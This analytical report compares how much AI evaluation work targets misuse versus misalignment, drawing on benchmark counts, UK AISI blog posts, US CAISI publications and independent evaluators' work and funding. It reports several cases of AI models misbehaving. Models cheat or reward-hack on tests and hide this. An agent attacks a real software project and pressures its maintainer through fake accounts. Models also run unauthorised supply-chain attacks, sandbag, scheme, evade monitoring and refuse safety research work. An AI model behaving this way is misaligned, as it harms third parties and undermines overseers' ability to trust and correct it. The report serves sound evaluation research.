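The agent benchmarks show the change more clearly because Li and colleagues applied the same categories to every year. Two of the 13 benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 mainly concern misalignment or autonomy, compared with eight of the 27 published since. The number of direct misuse benchmarks fell from three to one. If attacks on agents also count as misuse, the misuse total fell from eight to seven, so misalignment and autonomy went from six benchmarks behind to one ahead.

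The numbers are so small that one or two benchmarks in another category would change the ratios considerably. Misalignment also wasn't the only subject to grow, as benchmarks with several interacting agents rose from one to eight. Some of these test whether agents secretly cooperate against people's interests, which is close to misalignment, while others start with an agent that an attacker has already compromised.

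Public benchmarks of agent behaviour have therefore shifted towards testing for misalignment since 2024. It is less certain that public benchmarks as a whole have done so, because none of these collections tracks specialised hacking and biology tests over the same period.

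## What do the publications of government institutes show?

The British institute, UK AISI, publishes somewhat more about misuse than about misalignment. Its blog had one post on misalignment in 2024, six in 2025 and nine in the first ten months of 2026. In the same periods it had two, eight and 13 posts on misuse. But UK AISI keeps part of its work secret, especially on biology, so its posts are a poor guide to how it divides its time. The American institute, US CAISI, publishes much less, and most of the evaluations it has published are of Chinese models.

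### A count of UK AISI's blog posts

UK AISI is a research organisation inside the British government's technology department. Its blog announces tests, tools, grants and partnerships. On 26 October 2026, it listed 97 posts, of which 23 were from 2024, 33 from 2025 and 41 from 2026. Some posts have no date, but the list is in date order, so the year can be inferred from the posts on either side.

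The table uses the following coding rule:

- Each post counts once, under the danger that its title or one-sentence summary names.
- A post about a grant or partnership counts under a danger if it concerns only that danger.
- A post about a model misbehaving during a hacking test counts as misalignment, because its subject is the model's behaviour rather than its skill.
- Control research, which asks how to oversee models that may be misaligned, also counts as misalignment.
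- Posts that cover several dangers go in the last category, along with news about the institute.

| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 26 October | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability and defence | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Chemistry and biology | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Safeguards, crime and other misuse | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Misalignment and oversight | 1 | 6 | 9 | 16 |
| Autonomy and containment | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
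| Influence on people and society | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Testing methods and tools | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Several dangers, or institute news | 12 | 7 | 6 | 25 |
| All posts | 23 | 33 | 41 | 97 |

The first three rows together count as misuse. The ratio of misalignment posts to misuse posts hardly changed, from 0.8 in 2025 to 0.7 in 2026, even though both subjects grew.

The kind of misuse the posts covered changed much more. The eight misuse posts of 2025 covered subjects such as safeguards, data poisoning and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and none was about how well models can hack. In 2026, there were nine posts on cyber.

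The ratio for 2026 depends heavily on the third point of the coding rule. Four of the nine misalignment posts that year are about what models did during hacking tests. Counting those four as cyber would leave five posts on misalignment and 17 on misuse, a ratio of 0.3. Keeping them under misalignment and adding the two posts on autonomy and containment would raise the ratio to 0.8. One of those two posts introduces a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can break out of the isolated environments they are tested in.

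Five of the 16 misalignment posts are about control research, including four of the six from 2025. Another announces research grants and reports no test.

UK AISI had published at least two more posts by 1 December. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) counts as institute news, and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) counts as cyber.

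Posts, like evaluations, vary widely in how much work they represent. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack over many steps. After a model completed an earlier range, the institute built a series of harder ones that included Zero Energy. It consulted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the design, which has no deliberately planted way in. The two newer OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

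### Why the institute's own labels do not work

UK AISI labels its posts by subject. The two most common labels on the list, "Organisation" (35 posts) and "Red Team" (13 posts), do not correspond to types of danger, so they do not show whether a post concerns misuse or misalignment.

A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Of the 13 "Red Team" posts, seven are about jailbreaks, safeguards and related problems, and six are about misalignment. All six posts from February to October 2025 concern safeguards, attacks on models or the risks of open-weight models. Six of the seven posts since then concern misalignment, and the other introduces AISI's new method of jailbreaking well-defended systems. Treating "Red Team" as a single domain would hide this switch from misuse to misalignment.

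The institute's "Organisation" label covers the two joint British and American model tests of late 2024 as well as administrative news. In October 2026 the institute also gave this label to an investigation of why a model had attacked a real software project.

Another 27 posts have no label on the list, including eight of the nine cyber posts from 2026. The ninth is labelled "Engineering". Counting by these labels would therefore miss all the cyber research from 2026, the institute's busiest year for it.

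At least some of these posts have labels on their own pages. AISI's *Incident Report*, which describes agents attacking real targets during a test, has no label on the list but is labelled "Cyber & Autonomous Systems" on its own page. The Zero Energy results have the same label, so even a complete set of labels would group tests of hacking skill with reports of models acting without permission.

### How the subjects of the tests changed

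AISI published its first technical results in May 2024. It had tested leading models for cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, and for how well their safeguards worked. All the tests measured either capabilities or protection against misuse.

The joint tests with the American institute later that year were similar. The partners tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before their release. Both tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and the Claude test also covered safeguards. Neither included a section on whether the model would deceive or sabotage the people using it.

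In August 2024, AISI announced plans to work out what a convincing argument for the safety of a more advanced model would look like, with a focus on loss of control and autonomy. But its tests for loss of control still measured capability. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, describes 50 tasks that measure the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. It lists propensity evaluations as future work, on questions such as whether models try to preserve themselves or get round controls.

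Within about six months, in November 2025, the institute reported results from alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues placed models in the role of coding assistants at an AI company and checked whether the models would sabotage AI safety research.

Tests of four models found no confirmed case of sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. These refusals weaken the result, because a task a model refuses to start provides little evidence about whether it would have sabotaged the work.

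In April 2026 the institute published a larger, improved set of these tests, developed partly through its collaboration with Anthropic. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* explains the concern behind them. AI companies increasingly use their own models for research, so a misaligned model could make its successors less safe in ways that are hard to detect. A post three days earlier covered how a model's surroundings affect whether it acts against its user's intentions.

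By July, misalignment had begun to affect AISI's misuse tests. AISI calls the problem cheating, which includes reward hacking, and found that every model it had checked had tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so some high scores might have come from shortcuts rather than hacking skill.

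A more serious case followed on 28 July. The institute had been running one hacking challenge on several models, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled, to see what an attacker could achieve. According to AISI, in 10 of the 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In one of these, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it.

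AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that several teams worked on tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how the institute designs its tests. AISI resumed most testing around the start of October.

The interruption is visible in the blog. The nine posts from the incident report to 26 October include three on misaligned behaviour and two on biology, but none on how well models can hack. UK AISI had stopped some of the tests for security reasons, so a count of posts from that period alone could wrongly suggest that it had lost interest in cyber.

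Two of the misalignment posts follow up the incident. In September, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people's systems rely on) more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models. In October, it replayed the original scenario to examine Mythos 5's behaviour. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately.

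The original challenge tested hacking capability, so any accounts would list its cost under misuse, although the resulting posts count as misalignment. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) suggests that this overlap will continue, because the institute now sees risks emerging earlier, while companies are still developing a model.

### What the institute keeps secret

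UK AISI says in its research agenda that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. The agenda lists six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Dual-use science, which includes the biology and chemistry that could help someone make a weapon, is the only domain for which the institute gives no details.

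Biology is also absent from the examples of research on AISI's *About* page. The seven areas listed include alignment, control and autonomy, along with cyber misuse and safeguards. Going by those headings, the institute would appear to do more work on misalignment than on misuse, and none on biology.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives a very different impression. It summarises two years of tests, and the section on chemistry and biology describes a substantial programme:

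- Two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry, with scores from human experts for comparison.
- Long tasks in which a model writes instructions for a laboratory procedure. Researchers checked some of the instructions in a real laboratory.
- Questions with photographs of the kind a novice might take when an experiment goes wrong.
- A study in which non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus. Those with access to AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable version, compared with those who had only the internet.

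The institute also mentions studies of novices doing laboratory work and hopes to publish more of the results later. Despite these costly studies, its blog had no post specifically about chemistry or biology in 2025.

The next table compares the posts from 2024 and 2025 with the charts in the Trends Report. Each chart's category is based on its section of the report. The table leaves out charts on AI agents in general, societal effects and open-weight models.

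| Subject | Blog posts, 2024–2025 | Charts in the Trends Report |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | 1 | 5 |
| Cyber | 1 | 3 |
| Safeguards and other misuse | 8 | 3 |
| Misalignment, autonomy and control | 9 | 2 |

The posts are split almost evenly, with 10 on misuse and nine on the subjects in the last row. Eleven of the charts are about misuse and only two are about those other subjects. Both are about self-replication, which is a capability, so none of the charts in these sections shows how often a model misbehaves by choice. In the text, the institute reports that models could sandbag, or underperform on purpose, when told to, but that it had not caught one doing so unprompted.

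The institute can chart two years of progress only on tests it has run on many models, and its alignment tests were just weeks old when the report came out. The charts therefore understate new work on misalignment, while the posts understate sensitive work on misuse.

There is a similar gap in cyber between the institute's work and its blog posts. By May 2025 the institute had built more than 80 automated cyber evaluations and had experts probing models by hand, but it published nothing on its blog that year about how well models could hack.

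The blog also omits most tests of individual models. The institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems by late 2025, but the titles and summaries of its posts up to the end of that year name only five as the subject of a test. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Many of its findings go to government officials, security agencies and developers. The institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks because publishing a working jailbreak or a hard biology task could help the people its testing is meant to stop.

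Three posts on chemistry and biology in nearly three years are therefore no evidence that the subject gets little attention. The Trends Report shows that the programme is large, but it does not include staff hours or costs, so it is hard to say how much attention the subject gets.

Limited access to models also restricts what the institute can test and publish. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the two companies would not give the institute their new models to test. This was Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

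Access did not end completely. The Zero Energy test included GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled, which would normally require OpenAI's help. But if the institute publishes fewer model tests in future, that may be because companies have refused access, which could affect one domain more than another.

### Staff, budget and grants

UK AISI does not appear to publish staff and spending figures by team, which would be a good check on the publication counts. It reports total funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it has priority access to government computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion. None of these figures is broken down by risk.

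The totals help explain the rising number of posts. The institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, so its technical staff has roughly tripled. Work on misalignment could have grown several times without taking anyone from biology or cyber.

Grants are easier to classify by subject. The largest grant programme on AISI's blog is the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on AI alignment. In February 2026, AISI announced the programme's first 60 projects and said that new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. AISI had also made 20 awards for research on "systemic safety", the wider effects of AI on society. Applicants could request up to £200,000 each, so these awards should total no more than £4 million. AISI has announced no comparable grants on its blog for research on biological weapons or hacking.

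By this measure, misalignment is far ahead of misuse. But the grants fund research on making models safer, much of which may involve no testing of frontier models. The £27 million equals 41% of UK AISI's annual budget, but the institute doesn't necessarily spend that share on alignment, because the total includes money from partners and grants may run for several years. Its *About* page still lists more than £15 million in grant funding, which may be an older figure or exclude the partners' share.

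Practical reasons could explain the contrast between grants and in-house tests. Universities and non-profits can do much alignment research in the open. Tests for weapons risks are more likely to need secure facilities and help from government specialists, so an institute with access to both has good reason to keep that work in-house.

### US CAISI and the international network

The American institute is part of NIST, the national standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

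NIST's list of the institute's updates had 21 entries by December 2026, going back to late 2024. Six report model evaluations. One is a 2024 joint test with UK AISI, and the other five cover Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model.

Government evaluations of Chinese models are partly about economic competition. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) compares DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, and reports that the model performed well below the best recent models. NIST's summaries do not mention misalignment tests of any Chinese model.

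Many of the other entries are about partnerships or how to measure AI in general. For example, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI seeks comments on guidance that would apply to any subject. In a January notice, CAISI (2026) also asked for information on protecting AI agents from hijacking and hidden backdoors, a topic that would probably be counted as misuse.

Two of its publications come closer to misalignment. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, discusses models that cheat on tests, a problem that UK AISI also reported in July 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST published in October 2026 with two American security agencies, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for handling "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits. The definition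 excludes anything that the operator or an attacker told the agent to do, so it separates misalignment from misuse quite clearly. However, the practices are advice for companies, not test results.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes results from US CAISI's tests of the model's hacking skills, but NIST's list shows the institute testing only Chinese models since 2024. The institute evidently tests some American models and leaves it to the developers to publish the results. A count of the institute's own publications therefore misses these tests, and a count of system cards includes them only when the developer reports them.

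American government testing may shift further towards cyber. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. Weeks earlier, AI agents had broken into companies' systems without authorisation. Those break-ins raised questions about what models tend to do as well as what they can do, but the framework centres on their abilities.

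The international network of government institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has published little since it first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In July 2025, AISI published a summary of a joint exercise in which members tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. Fraud and cybersecurity threats are misuse risks, but leaks can also result from an agent's ordinary error. The summary does not mention deception, sabotage or loss of control. The network's two publications in 2026 were about good practice in evaluation rather than a particular danger.

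Ten other countries have set up similar institutes, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Adding their publications to the British and American totals could count some tests more than once, because institutes often work together and each partner may announce the result. The Kimi K3 cyber evaluation is on both the British and American lists, so adding those lists together would count it twice.

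## What do independent evaluators test, and who pays them?

The outside testers named in system cards seem to focus more on misuse than developers' own teams do. Several organisations test models' skills in biology and hacking, while Apollo Research is often the only one checking for deception. Outside the cards, however, METR now publishes mostly about loss of control, and much of that work concerns whole companies instead of single models. These patterns are weak evidence of which danger evaluators consider more important, because each evaluator tests what it specialises in and what developers allow it to test.

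### How much testing outsiders do

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, an average of nearly five per card, while others ran about 166, or roughly two per card.

The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from the developers they help evaluate. Their funding comes largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Even a random allocation would leave some funders supporting more evaluators than others, but the study found that the funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. This comparison can't explain why. Perhaps only a few foundations are interested in the field, or perhaps evaluators all apply to the same ones.

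The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. If a developer pays an evaluator under a confidential contract, the developer's share of the funding will look smaller than it is. The study also omits developers that publish no system cards.

The abstract's totals combine all dangers, so they don't show whether outsiders test more for misuse. Labelling each of the 519 evaluations with a risk domain would show this. Classifying them by the evaluator's speciality, such as biology for SecureBio, would be quicker, but it would not work for government institutes, which test several domains, or for the 68% of evaluations that developers ran themselves.

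The split between internal and external testing also depends on whether tests are classified by who ran them or who built them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, Google and xAI all used the Virology Capabilities Test in-house, and OpenAI's virology questions came from SecureBio. Google tested its model's AI research skills with agent software from METR. The companies ran these tests themselves, but the tests are partly external if classified by who built them. Outsiders therefore have more influence on biology testing than the number of named outside tests suggests.

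### The main specialists

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports, starting with one on GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. The table adds two other kinds of work from METR's *Updates*, up to 5 November 2026.

| Year | Model evaluation reports | Reviews of developers' risk assessments | Attempts to defeat developers' monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
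| 2023 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 2026 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The number of METR's model reports fell sharply in 2026, but this exaggerates the decline in its work. The total for all three columns fell much less, from 11 to eight, and it leaves out some of METR's largest projects that year, including two risk assessment exercises, in February to March and August to October, and an investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved when they broke into Hugging Face.

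The list of model reports is also incomplete. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions capability evaluations of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, none of which has a report on the list. Three of the nine 2025 reports on the list cover Chinese models, which METR tested without the developers' involvement.

METR describes its past research as measuring what AI agents can do on a computer. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might take actions no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. Its current proposal for assessing developers covers alignment, control over internal agents, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

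The change is clearest in METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report has about 11 pages on what the agents could do, 12 on whether they would attempt something harmful, and 9 on whether safeguards would stop them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company.

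METR, one of the main evaluators of loss of control, gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and artificial demonstrations of misalignment, which are the easiest tests to count as misalignment testing. It relied more on records of incidents, some of which companies had reported privately, and on cases where models cheated in its own tests.

Apollo Research has kept a narrower focus on scheming. Its *Scheming research* includes a December 2024 study that found several leading models capable of scheming when strongly pushed towards a goal. It tested OpenAI's o1 the same year. Apollo says it ran evaluations for all major AI companies in 2025. In the first seven months of 2026, its named engagements included at least five models or model families: Claude 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol.

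SecureBio and Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) each tested two of the flagship models in the July 2026 index, GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark. SecureBio covered biology and Irregular covered hacking. Irregular gave GPT-5.5 a set of separate hacking challenges and a benchmark called CyScenarioBench.

Several other organisations appear less often. Deloitte, Faculty AI and Frontier Design worked with Meta on biology. Scale AI tested whether Meta's model resisted harmful requests, and Handshake AI tested whether it withstood jailbreaks. Google used Dreadnode and Vaultis as well as Apollo. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also names FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs, which test safeguards, including resistance to jailbreaks.

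Judging by this work, ten of these organisations test mainly for misuse, and two, METR and Apollo, test mainly for autonomy or misalignment. Dreadnode and Vaultis could belong to either group.

### Outside tests of recent models

The next table shows which outside organisations tested which domain.

| Model | Weapons | Cyber | Autonomy | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | – | – | METR | – |
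| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | US nuclear security agency | – | METR | UK AISI |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) | – | – | METR | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | – | UK AISI | – | UK AISI |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | SecureBio, US CAISI | Irregular, US CAISI, UK AISI | – | Apollo |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Tester not specified | Tester not specified | Tester not specified | Tester not specified |
| Muse Spark (2026) | SecureBio, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design | Irregular | – | Apollo |
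| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | – | – | METR | Apollo, UK AISI |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | – | – | METR | – |

A model with a dash may still have been tested. The rows for Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark use the Future of Life Institute's lists of outside testers, which cover every domain. The other rows rely mostly on what METR, Apollo and UK AISI have published about their own work, so they are likely to miss tests of biology and hacking.

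Three models have enough detail to compare outside tests with in-house ones. The in-house figures below count the entries in the index, excluding those for tests that outsiders ran. The outside figures count each named organisation once for every domain it tested. Misuse here means weapons and cyber combined.

| Model | In-house misuse | In-house misalignment | Ratio | Outside misuse | Outside misalignment | Ratio |
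|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 6 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 3 | 0.3 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Muse Spark | 7 | 4 at most | 0.6 at most | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 24 | 13 at most | 0.5 at most | 11 | 3 | 0.3 |

Outside testing leans further towards misuse than in-house testing does. There are 0.3 outside engagements on misalignment for every one on misuse, compared with a ratio of up to 0.5 for in-house entries. Most of the difference comes from Meta, and there is no difference for Anthropic's model.

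Meta's figure is also the least certain. Its four biology partners helped with threat modelling and experimental design as well as testing, so some of them may never have tested the model. Counting the four as one engagement would cut the outside misuse total from 11 to eight and raise the overall ratio to 0.4. Adding the two companies that tested Meta's safeguards would increase the misuse total and lower the ratio.

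Google doesn't fit the pattern. The index has one entry for outside testing of Gemini 3.1 Pro in each of five areas: weapons, cyber, AI research, misalignment and manipulation. The test listed under AI research checked whether a scheming model could sabotage the development of its successor, so it belongs under misalignment. That gives two outside entries on misalignment and two on weapons and cyber combined, a ratio of 1.0, compared with 0.8 for Google's in-house testing.

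Brundage and colleagues describe outside assessments more generally as focused on biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear and deception-related risks. The first four usually come under misuse. They rely partly on their own experience where published evidence is lacking, and several of them work for METR or Apollo.

Including METR's work on monitoring and risk reports would raise the outside misalignment total from three to seven, still short of the 11 on misuse. The four additions are two of METR's reviews in 2026 and both its attempts to defeat monitoring, which mainly concern misalignment. However, they aren't tied to any of the three models in the table, and METR publishes its work more fully than most evaluators do. A full list of SecureBio's and Irregular's work that year might widen the gap again.

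Five of the nine companies in the index have no known outside testing of their flagship model before release. Z.ai told the Institute that it had commissioned none, and xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral have not publicly described any. Counts of outside tests by domain therefore cover only four companies, all American.

### Who pays

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results, and it gives testers free use of its models as needed. The index lists only UK AISI, US CAISI and METR as having no financial ties to OpenAI. This suggests OpenAI paid or otherwise supported SecureBio, Irregular and Apollo, so its money probably went to tests of both misuse and misalignment.

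Government evaluators with no financial ties to OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 on biology and hacking, but Apollo was the only named outside tester for misalignment. A reader who trusts only financially independent testers would have outside evidence about the model's potential for misuse but none about its alignment.

Google also pays outside testers for their time and says the payment does not depend on their conclusions. The index does not specify Anthropic's or Meta's financial arrangements with their outside testers.

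METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does accept free use of companies' models, which is financially valuable. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a philanthropic programme housed at TED), several foundations, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

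In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. By comparison, UK AISI's total annual funding is £66 million, although METR's commitments may cover more than a year. METR will spend the money on work on autonomous capabilities, monitoring, risk assessments and incidents, so more of it will go to loss of control than to misuse. SecureBio and Irregular have not published similar figures, so the overall split of private money between the two is unknown.

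Sometimes the organisation that pays for a test is neither the tester nor the main user of the results. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund and coordinate Panoplia Laboratories' laboratory trial with novices. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs philanthropic donations, describes a grant for FAR.AI to develop manipulation evaluations for a consortium serving the EU AI Office. Another grant gives Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month task force on manipulation. Donors are therefore paying for tests that a regulator needs on manipulation, which most system cards cover only briefly.

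Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators competing for contracts may become lenient towards the companies that hire them. They cite Arthur Andersen, which earned $25 million for auditing the failed energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting for it. An auditor that also consults for its client has more to lose by upsetting that client, and may end up auditing work it helped to design.

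AI evaluators could face a similar conflict. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a legally stated social purpose. It cited growing demand for its research and evaluations, and it set up a separate product team that is starting with software for monitoring AI agents. If the developers whose models Apollo tests also buy this software, Apollo will have a commercial interest in keeping them as customers. Apollo says it has introduced governance rules to protect its mission.

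There is little direct evidence of how developers' payments affect evaluators. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated a market in which the evaluator becomes a business paid by the developers it tests. In two runs where language models made the decisions, average attention to safety fell slightly and the market became less concentrated. In a larger set of runs with simple decision rules, the market became more concentrated, though that result could easily be chance. These results can't show whether paid evaluators are biased.

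Other possible sources of funding include insurers, regulators and an industry-wide levy. Insurers have their own reasons to want accurate estimates of risk. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these options yet, because so little research exists on how well they work.

### Why a portfolio is not a list of priorities

Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI safety testing. They estimate that METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo has 15 to 20. Eight organisations, all in the United States or Britain, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to coordinate standards.

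There are so few specialist evaluators that their availability can determine what outsiders test. A developer that wants an independent test for scheming has few alternatives to Apollo, while one that wants help with biology can choose among several organisations, including large consultancies. Meta's four biology partners and single misalignment partner may reflect the number of evaluators available in each field more than Meta's view of the risks.

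Evaluators can also only test what developers give them. According to Brundage and colleagues, most have the same access as ordinary users, and a few get early or deeper access. When UK AISI tested an unreleased version of Opus 4.7 for misalignment, it could read the model's full written reasoning. An evaluator without that access could still ask a model biology questions, but would find it harder to tell whether the model was sandbagging or had detected that it was being tested. Restricted access may therefore limit outside testing for misalignment more than for misuse.

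Confidential contracts hide some of the work. Outside testers need OpenAI's approval to publish results of pre-release tests, and OpenAI has the final say over what its system cards include. Google also decides what its cards say about outside tests. Some government findings never become public, at the testers' own request.

Disclosure also changes over time. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that Google did not typically name its outside testers. Six months later, the index named three, based on information from Google. This doesn't necessarily mean that Google had started using more testers.

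The amount of work behind each engagement varies just as much. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments rarely last more than a few weeks and that developers often allow only days. At both OpenAI and Google, the longest continuous access before a release was between two and three weeks. SecureBio spent about a week on GPT-5.5. METR's Frontier Risk Report covers four companies over a month-long assessment window. A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to disable or fool the company's monitoring. METR later did the same for three weeks at OpenAI, with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

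METR and Apollo Research now argue against relying on tests of a finished model. METR thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are a more promising way to study misalignment. In September 2026, Apollo argued that testing a model's final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It wants evaluators to work inside AI developers with the same access as employees.

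System cards already omit some of this work. The July 2026 index found no mention of an independent review of internal safety evaluations for any of the nine companies' flagship models. Yet METR had published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, including one on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, by the time the Institute finished collecting evidence in early June. If more outside work on misalignment moves into company-wide assessments, system cards could include fewer misalignment tests even as evaluators spend more time on the subject.

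## How well do published counts track real effort?

Page counts are a poor guide to how a developer divides its effort at any one moment, but a better guide to large increases over time. A developer may disclose more of its work on one danger than on another, and may need more pages to describe the same amount of work. Nobody outside the companies knows how big these differences are, but plausible ones are enough to reverse the comparison between misuse and misalignment in Anthropic's cards.

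### A simple model of page counts

For any domain:

pages = effort × share disclosed × pages per unit of disclosed work

The last term is verbosity, or how much a developer writes about each hour of work that it discloses.

Suppose a company spends 1,000 hours testing for biological risks and 1,000 hours testing alignment. It discloses 30% of the biology work and 90% of the alignment work, and writes one page for every ten hours disclosed. Biology then gets 30 pages and alignment gets 90, or 25% and 75% of the total, even though the effort was equal. If the company also writes twice as many pages per disclosed hour of alignment work, alignment's share rises to 86%.

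The same model can be used to estimate effort from page counts. The next table uses the ratio of misalignment pages to misuse pages in each of four cards to estimate the ratio of misalignment effort to misuse effort, assuming equal verbosity. The disclosure rates are invented. In both scenarios the developer discloses 90% of its misalignment work.

| Card | Misalignment pages per misuse page | Effort ratio if 60% of misuse work is disclosed | Effort ratio if 30% of misuse work is disclosed |
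|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

All three Anthropic cards imply more effort on misalignment than on misuse at a rate of 60%, but none does at 30%. The 30% rate is probably too low for misuse as a whole, because cyber tests are usually safer to describe than biology tests, but no published figure rules it out.

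### What tests cost

Some of the tests that take the most work barely appear in system cards. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the details of the laboratory trial with 153 novices that Musheno summarised. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a secure biology laboratory. Since 128 participants attended at least 35 sessions, the participants put in between 18,000 and 24,000 hours in total. That figure excludes the time of the staff who ran the laboratory and judged the results.

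The main result was that 5.2% of participants with access to AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. However, the group with models got further through most of the intermediate steps.

A count of system cards might not credit this trial to any developer. The trial used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran from June to August 2025, but its results appeared in February 2026. By then Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

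Computer-based studies need no laboratory but can still take months. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had ten people without scientific backgrounds work through written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. A second group, 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, did longer tasks.

The Frontier Model Forum gives rough timings for different kinds of capability assessment:

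- Comparing a new model with earlier ones, mostly on automated benchmarks, can take a few days.
- Testing for a specific skill that an attacker would need takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results are worrying.
- Simulating a large part of an attack, for instance in a trial with novices, is "extremely resource intensive". The Forum suggests that it may be better to run such studies periodically than for every model.

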